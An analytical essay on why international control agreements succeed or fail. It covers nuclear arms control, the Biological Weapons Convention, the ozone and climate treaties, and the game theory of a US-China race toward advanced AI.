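In January 1946 the United Nations created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to keep atomic energy peaceful. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the negotiations for lessons about technologies such as AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within months, partly because people had just seen what the bomb could do.

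The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted by a panel of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel did not believe that inspectors could control atomic energy while each country ran its own industry. The same uranium and factories can serve power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The panel wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and all plants that could make bomb material. Countries would keep only the safer work, such as running power stations under licence. Any such mine or plant outside the Authority's control would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess at intentions.

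The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. The panel had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to insist on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe consider other changes important too: Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

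He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The two plans put the same steps in almost the opposite order.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First | A survey of resources and a working system of control, with punishments | A ban on making, keeping and using the bomb |
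| Later | An end to bomb-making and the disposal of American bombs | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| Last | Full disclosure of how to make bombs to the Authority | Measures to make sure that countries obey |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that its only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. It would have to reveal both, and the United States could then leave the talks with all its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, while the Soviet army in Europe remained much larger than the American one.

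Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by moving in small steps, each giving up a little and waiting for the other to do the same. That works best when they have similar arsenals. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up in return for American ones, so it could offer only information, which it could not take back.

The public quarrel was mostly about the veto, which mattered much less. Wallace and others argued that if a country broke the treaty, the rest would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, a contemporary report in Time, adds that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to accept punishment too. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

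The Soviet position moved slightly. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, years earlier than most American planners expected. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

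### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Many American leaders thought they had plenty of time, and a joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. American leaders also relied on the bomb to protect Europe while their soldiers went home.

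Better diplomacy would not have removed these obstacles. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or leaders who cared much more about the distant future. They had far less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones, but the documents from Stalin's archive point to the same conclusion.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser at the talks, was more hopeful. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the magazine of the UN's nuclear agency, he argued that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that a similar treaty in 1948 could probably have slowed or even prevented the arms race. But the 1968 treaty let five countries, including the Soviet Union, keep their bombs. In 1948 the same terms would have left the United States as the only nuclear power, and Stalin seems unlikely to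 have accepted that. If the Americans had instead agreed to disarm, he might have signed and kept working on a bomb in secret.

### What else inspectors see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. With enough inspectors, neither side would need to trust the other.

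Inspectors who look hard enough to find hidden weapons also learn other things, such as where the air force keeps its aircraft or which bases are poorly defended. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 unit a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success in any year. Success would leave the state 60 units better off than being caught and punished, so a year of cheating is worth 5 on average, after costs. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 more than being punished, and the state loses that 10 if its programme either succeeds or is discovered. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the combined chance of success or discovery reaches 50 per cent, which requires inspectors to have at least a 44 per cent chance of discovering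 a programme that has not yet succeeded. If inspections become too dangerous to the state when that chance of discovery reaches, say, 30 per cent, no agreement is possible.

States can avoid the problem when they can watch each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They reached no such agreement on armies and aircraft. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would show how small its stocks of war material were, and so how little its promise to defend France was worth.

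By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that hid weapons and organised his bodyguards. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

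The argument also fits the Baruch Plan. In the late 1940s some American generals and writers openly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke of it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites. An international survey would have located those sites for them. But since Stalin wanted a bomb anyway, the talks might well have failed even if inspections had been harmless. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals must be open to a deal before the details of checking it matter.

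### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, the United States already had nuclear ones, and a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

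The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Around 1974 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed about 30,000 people at its height and the whole programme employed about 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. By his account, one factory in Kazakhstan could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war. These figures are Alibek's estimates, but other defectors and later site visits confirmed that the programme was enormous.

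In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. A few days of inspection in 1979 might have settled the cause.

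Inspecting for biological weapons is difficult because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive, and a small hidden sample is enough to restart production. In the 1990s the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare their important laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

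In Coe and Vaynman's model, both complaints can be true at once, because an inspection can be too limited to find a weapon and still reveal a secret. The United States had secrets to protect, including a project to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, think that the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories mainly to protect its own.

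The members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. In 2026 the convention still had no inspectors, and its next full review is due by the end of 2027.

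Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement in which neither side arms. By that definition the United States and the Soviet Union never had one, so the convention does not contradict their model, even though countries agreed to ban weapons that nobody could count from outside and nobody would inspect. The model is less helpful in explaining why the Americans signed. The best explanation is that they did not want biological weapons even if others had them, so a Soviet violation would harm them less than a violation of a nuclear agreement. Most of the convention's nearly 190 members probably have little use for such weapons either. A ban without inspections can work for countries like these, but it gave the rest of the world almost no protection against the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons most.

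### Counting missiles

The American and Soviet governments had more success limiting nuclear missiles once each could count the other's. In 1964 they failed to agree on a freeze. By 1972 both had satellites that could photograph missile silos, and that year they signed SALT I, which limited the number of launchers and did not require inspections.

Satellites could miss smaller missiles carried on trucks. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This procedure made an agreement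 possible because inspectors could get the information they needed without learning secrets they might misuse.

New START took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid their exact shape. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020.

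The inspections never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year later, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. President Putin complained that Western specialists had helped Ukrainian drones attack Russia's bomber bases, and that Western governments now wanted to inspect such sites. He had other reasons to put pressure on the United States, but the complaint is what Coe and Vaynman would expect, because the same inspections had become more dangerous to Russia now that the information might help somebody attack it.

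Both countries said they would keep to the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin offered to extend them, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not in talks and that Russia saw no point in making further offers. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that a Kremlin spokesman said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

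On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. By December they had not begun negotiations on limits.

Inspection does not explain this last failure very well, because Putin's offer did not depend on it. The American government wanted a better agreement that included China, which is expanding its arsenal but still has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States. Limits are harder to set for three countries than for two. If Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, and the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined, no limits will satisfy both unless China has no warheads.

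Satellite images still show how many silos, submarines and bombers each side has, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Four hundred silos look the same from space whether they hold 400 warheads or 1,200. Each side must now guess the number, and a cautious planner will guess high. The Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check most of the freeze, but the promise about warheads would need inspectors or a good deal of trust.

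### Racing against nobody

Overestimating a rival's efforts can lead a country to start an arms race that the rival has not joined. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued on a small scale. Meanwhile, the American Manhattan Project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

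Late in 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that German physicists had not even built a working reactor. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, the work was nearly finished, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. After the United States used the bomb on Japan, the Soviet Union sped up its own project, so the American effort to beat Germany to the bomb had helped turn the Soviet Union into a competitor.

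Something similar may have happened with biological weapons. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had never stopped its programme, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Nixon really had ended the programme, but he had offered no proof that a suspicious Soviet official would accept. It is hard to know how many of those officials truly believed in a secret American programme, since the claim also helped them justify asking for money for their own.

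## The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

A country that cuts its carbon emissions alone pays the whole cost of the cuts but shares the benefit with every other country. It does not risk invasion, as a country that disarms alone may, but a climate treaty still has to overcome free riding among nearly 200 countries. The treaty that protects the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, faced the same problem and largely overcame it.

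### Why large agreements shrink

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and keeping the terms than by leaving. Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

To see why, suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If all 100 cut, each receives 100 and pays 3.5, for a gain of 96.5.

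Suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and its members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would each pay 3.5 to receive 3, so they do nothing. Four members each gain 0.5, and none wants to leave because the other three would then stop cutting and the gain would disappear. A fifth country stays out because it already receives 4 without paying anything, while joining would leave it with 1.5 after it received 5 and paid 3.5. Members of a larger treaty would leave for the same reason until four remained. The world then gains 386 out of a possible 9,650.

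The members could make John Nash's threat to stop cutting emissions forever if anyone left. But if one country left a treaty of 100, the other 99 would still gain 95.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would soon agree to carry on, and a country thinking of leaving knows this. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this is why such threats can fail among three or more countries that are free to renegotiate.

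In this example, a large treaty can survive only when countries gain little from it. If cutting emissions cost 98.5 instead of 3.5, 99 countries would sign and stay, because if one left, the other 98 would lose by continuing to cut. But even full cooperation would give each country a net gain of only 1.5. Having many signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has achieved much.

### A penalty for staying out

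Suppose the members also restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions lower each outsider's payoff by 0.05. The table shows a country's payoff, depending on how many others have joined.

| Other members | It joins | It stays out, no penalty | It stays out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 60 | 57 |
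| 99 | 96.5 | 99 | 94.05 |

Joining leaves a country 2.5 worse off after counting the benefit of its own cuts, and 50 members impose a penalty of the same size on countries outside the treaty. The treaty still shrinks to four members if it has fewer than 50, but above 50 each new member raises the penalty until all 100 countries have joined. Cutting emissions is still a prisoner's dilemma, but joining the treaty has become an assurance game. Negotiators still have to assemble the first 51 members, for instance by writing that the treaty takes effect only when 51 countries have ratified it.

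The example assumes that the penalty does not hurt the members. In practice, trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, and a country will ignore a threat that its trading partners would be foolish to carry out.

### How the ozone treaty worked

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later revisions turned this into a complete phase-out and added other chemicals.

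The ozone treaty was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, which had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. These sums cover more than a century and depend on the value the agency put on a life, but even a tenth of the $1.4 trillion would have justified the cost. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the calculated benefits exceeded the costs for most countries.

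The chemical industry also stood to gain from the treaty. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the companies that made CFCs were best placed to develop substitutes, and the treaty created a market for the substitutes as it closed the market for CFCs.

But American cuts could not protect the ozone layer if production moved elsewhere. The protocol therefore bans members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that have not joined. The ban was credible because it served members' own interests by preventing factories from moving abroad and selling back to them, a problem known as leakage. No member ever had to impose it. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadlines, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this threat was also effective.

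Poorer countries got more time to reach the same limits, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, covered their extra costs. Barrett doubts that payments alone can sustain a treaty, since somebody then has to make the rich countries pay. Here the payments helped partly by making the threat of trade restrictions fair. Punishing a poor country for refusing an expensive phase-out would have been hard to defend, but once the fund covered the expense, refusing looked more like free riding. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

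By then, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Progress is uneven from year to year. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reports that unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000.

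CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding limits, was meant to.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to blow foam insulation, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected because emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The gas had become relatively more common in the northern hemisphere, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia.

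The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent air measurements from South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

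Detection did not require access to any country's territory, because the air carried the evidence to stations in neighbouring countries. The need for such access has been a major obstacle to arms treaties. But nobody has located the rest of the increase with confidence, because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

That weakness remains. At their November meeting, members discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Measurements also show higher emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the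 assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found this assumption badly wrong.

### Kyoto: penalties a country imposed on itself

Countries were promising to cut carbon emissions before the climate treaties existed. In 1988 a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. By 2004 they had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, but none did.

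The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrial countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Russia's industry had collapsed, so its emissions were far below its limit and it could sell permits it did not need. Barrett points out that the treaty required very few countries to reduce emissions at all.

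The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, but President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Canada ratified and promised a cut of 6 per cent, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to take part. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and it was out a year later. "There were no penalties for dropping out," the economist William Nordhaus said in a lecture described in *IIASA's A new model for climate treaties* (2014).

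Barrett contrasts this with world trade rules, under which the injured country punishes the violator. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before an election in which Florida mattered. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. A climate treaty is harder to enforce this way because a country that pollutes too much harms everyone a little, so retaliating is rarely worthwhile for any single victim.

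### Paris: everyone chooses their own target

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own plan, reports on it, and submits a new one every five years. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. Nearly every country joined, as Barrett's theory would predict for an agreement that requires so little.

| | Who had to cut | Cost of staying out or falling short | United States in late 2026 |
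|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Everyone, with more time for poorer countries | Loss of trade in the controlled goods | Member |
| Kyoto | Industrial countries, for five years | A larger cut later, if the country agreed to one | Never ratified |
| Paris | Everyone, by as much as each chose | None | Outside |

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026).

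Global emissions have stopped growing quickly but have not clearly begun to fall. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, down 0.4 per cent but still about two-thirds more than in 1990. The conflict in Iran caused part of the fall by reducing oil use. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use changes, rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

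The annual climate talks in Antalya in November ran longer than any before them. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The talks work by consensus, so they tend to settle on what the least willing country will accept, or end without an agreement.

### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

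A trade penalty would be harder to use for the climate than it was for ozone, because CFCs were in a limited range of products, whereas making almost anything releases some carbon dioxide. Barrett considered it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded good.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) avoids that calculation. Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly they were made. He modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without tariffs, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly all the regions. At $100, even 10 per cent was not enough for a full club. Likewise, if cutting emissions in the invented example cost 6.5 instead of 3.5, the penalty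 would need 110 members to work, and there are only 100 countries.

A uniform tariff is simple, but it also applies to an outsider's clean exports and probably breaks current trade rules. Barrett's older worry applies to this tariff too. If the countries outside the club think the terms are unfair, they may retaliate, and the club will have started a trade war. Nordhaus's model does not include retaliation, and the most likely outsider in 2026 is the United States, which is well able to do so.

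The European Union has tried a narrower measure, a carbon border charge that has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer will pay €150 per tonne of steel once the charge applies in full in 2034. If the manufacturer has already paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer will pay €90. Until 2034, European producers get some of their permits free, and the charge on importers is reduced to match.

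This charge mainly prevents leakage. It gives exporting countries little reason to clean up the steel they use themselves, but it does give them a reason to tax carbon, since otherwise Europe collects the money. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both had been planning this for some time, so the charge may only have sped up their plans. India has objected to the charge, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so it is too early to measure an effect on emissions.

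### The case for Paris

Defenders of the Paris Agreement argue that it works by changing what governments and investors expect. If a car company thinks most countries will restrict petrol cars by 2040, it will invest in batteries now. Batteries then get cheaper, which makes the restrictions easier to pass.

In the invented example, lowering the cost of cutting emissions could matter more than any penalty. If the cost falls from 3.5 to 2, a trade penalty starts to work at 20 members instead of 50. If it falls below 1, every country cuts emissions in its own interest and no treaty is necessary. The ozone treaty benefited from a similar effect, since its deadlines created a market for substitutes.

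The *UNFCCC's Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya talks, defends the Paris Agreement with figures. Before Paris, some projections had the world warming by more than 4°C. If countries fully carry out their current plans, the figure is about 2.6°C. Diplomats wrote this draft about their own agreement, and the comparison makes the agreement look better than it should, because it sets some of the gloomier old projections against promises that countries may not keep. Solar panels had also been getting cheaper for decades before 2015, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Paris probably accounts for some of the improvement, but not all of it, and nobody knows how much.

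The American withdrawal is a partial test of whether other countries were cutting emissions mainly in return for American cuts. If they were, they should have begun to abandon their own cuts. Sadasivam's 2025 review of the year in the magazine Grist instead describes a rush to build renewable energy, led by China. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans, and in Antalya about 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project.

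They would have to meet more than all of it for fossil fuel use to fall steadily. The American departure also did harm. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN's projection of future warming is about 0.1°C higher than last year's, partly because American promises no longer count.

In 2008, Barrett advised governments to stop putting every gas and industry into one agreement, and to give each its own treaty with whatever enforcement suits it. Governments have done this once on a large scale. In 2016, in Kigali, they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund and trade restrictions. HFCs are greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. *IGSD's Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an advocacy group, estimates that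 an ambitious phase-down, together with more efficient cooling equipment, could avoid the equivalent of up to 460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over four decades. The upper figure equals about 12 years of fossil fuel emissions at the present rate.

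## The United States and China on advanced AI

Nearly all of the most capable AI models come from the United States and China, so an agreement to limit such models would need far fewer signatures than a climate treaty. But each country sees the other as its chief military rival. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this among the signs that Americans have come to believe a race is already under way.

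### Three views of the contest

People who disagree about the race mostly disagree about what each country stands to gain or lose. The table gives invented payoffs for one of the two countries, on a scale from 0 (the worst future) to 100 (the best). Racing means building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as fast as possible.

| | Falling behind is intolerable | Racing endangers everyone | Being first decides little |
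|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 90 | 36 | 45 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Both race | 30 | 12 | 35 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world. If he is right, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that a lead makes development safer, because two closely matched countries will abandon caution for fear of each other.

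*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this argument assumes AI can give one superpower a decisive advantage over the other. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who doubt it. Some expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear weapons.

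Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premise in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) but draw the opposite conclusion. If a technology is powerful enough to defeat a superpower, its makers may lose control of it, and the other superpower may go to war to stop them. The second column adds to the figures in the first a 60 per cent chance that any race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 36, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

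With these figures, the game changes only when the risk of catastrophe is above about 44 per cent. At 10 per cent, racing alone is still worth 81. Two officials who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks superintelligence is easier to control than the other does.

The second column also gives defeat the same value as extinction. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people accept the arms-race picture too readily, since winning the race doesn't help a country if its AI escapes control. Suppose that living under a victorious rival is worth 20, and that the risk of extinction is 60 per cent if one country races and 90 per cent if both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets 8 by holding back and only 3 by joining in, and holding back is its best choice whatever the rival does.

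In the third column, the country that finishes first gains little lasting advantage, and each country does best by matching the other. Each should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose a Chinese planner is 60 per cent confident that the United States will hold back. If American speeches about winning lower that confidence to 40 per cent, the planner will recommend racing, even though neither country's goals have changed.

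Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, rather than to use AI in its economy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear intent on building superintelligence. But Americans have given China some reason to worry. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

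None of this proves that China will hold back, since its government could change its mind or could already have a secret project. But if the third column is right, an American sprint meant to guard against such a project would make one more likely.

A race could also lead to war before anyone finished it. Rendall and colleagues describe how racing would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. Even a mistaken fear that the other side's AI would soon be able to find its submarines might make a country quick to fire.

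### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to two years, partly because they measure different things. The 2026 Stanford AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. But models with similar test scores can still differ greatly on difficult work, particularly when both countries' models get most of the test questions right.

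The gap looks larger when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds a longer delay in hacking ability. *America First* describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model. All of these comparisons are uncertain because companies keep some models private.

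Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

American export controls help to preserve that lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that these companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. In November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they can rent computing power without importing the chips.

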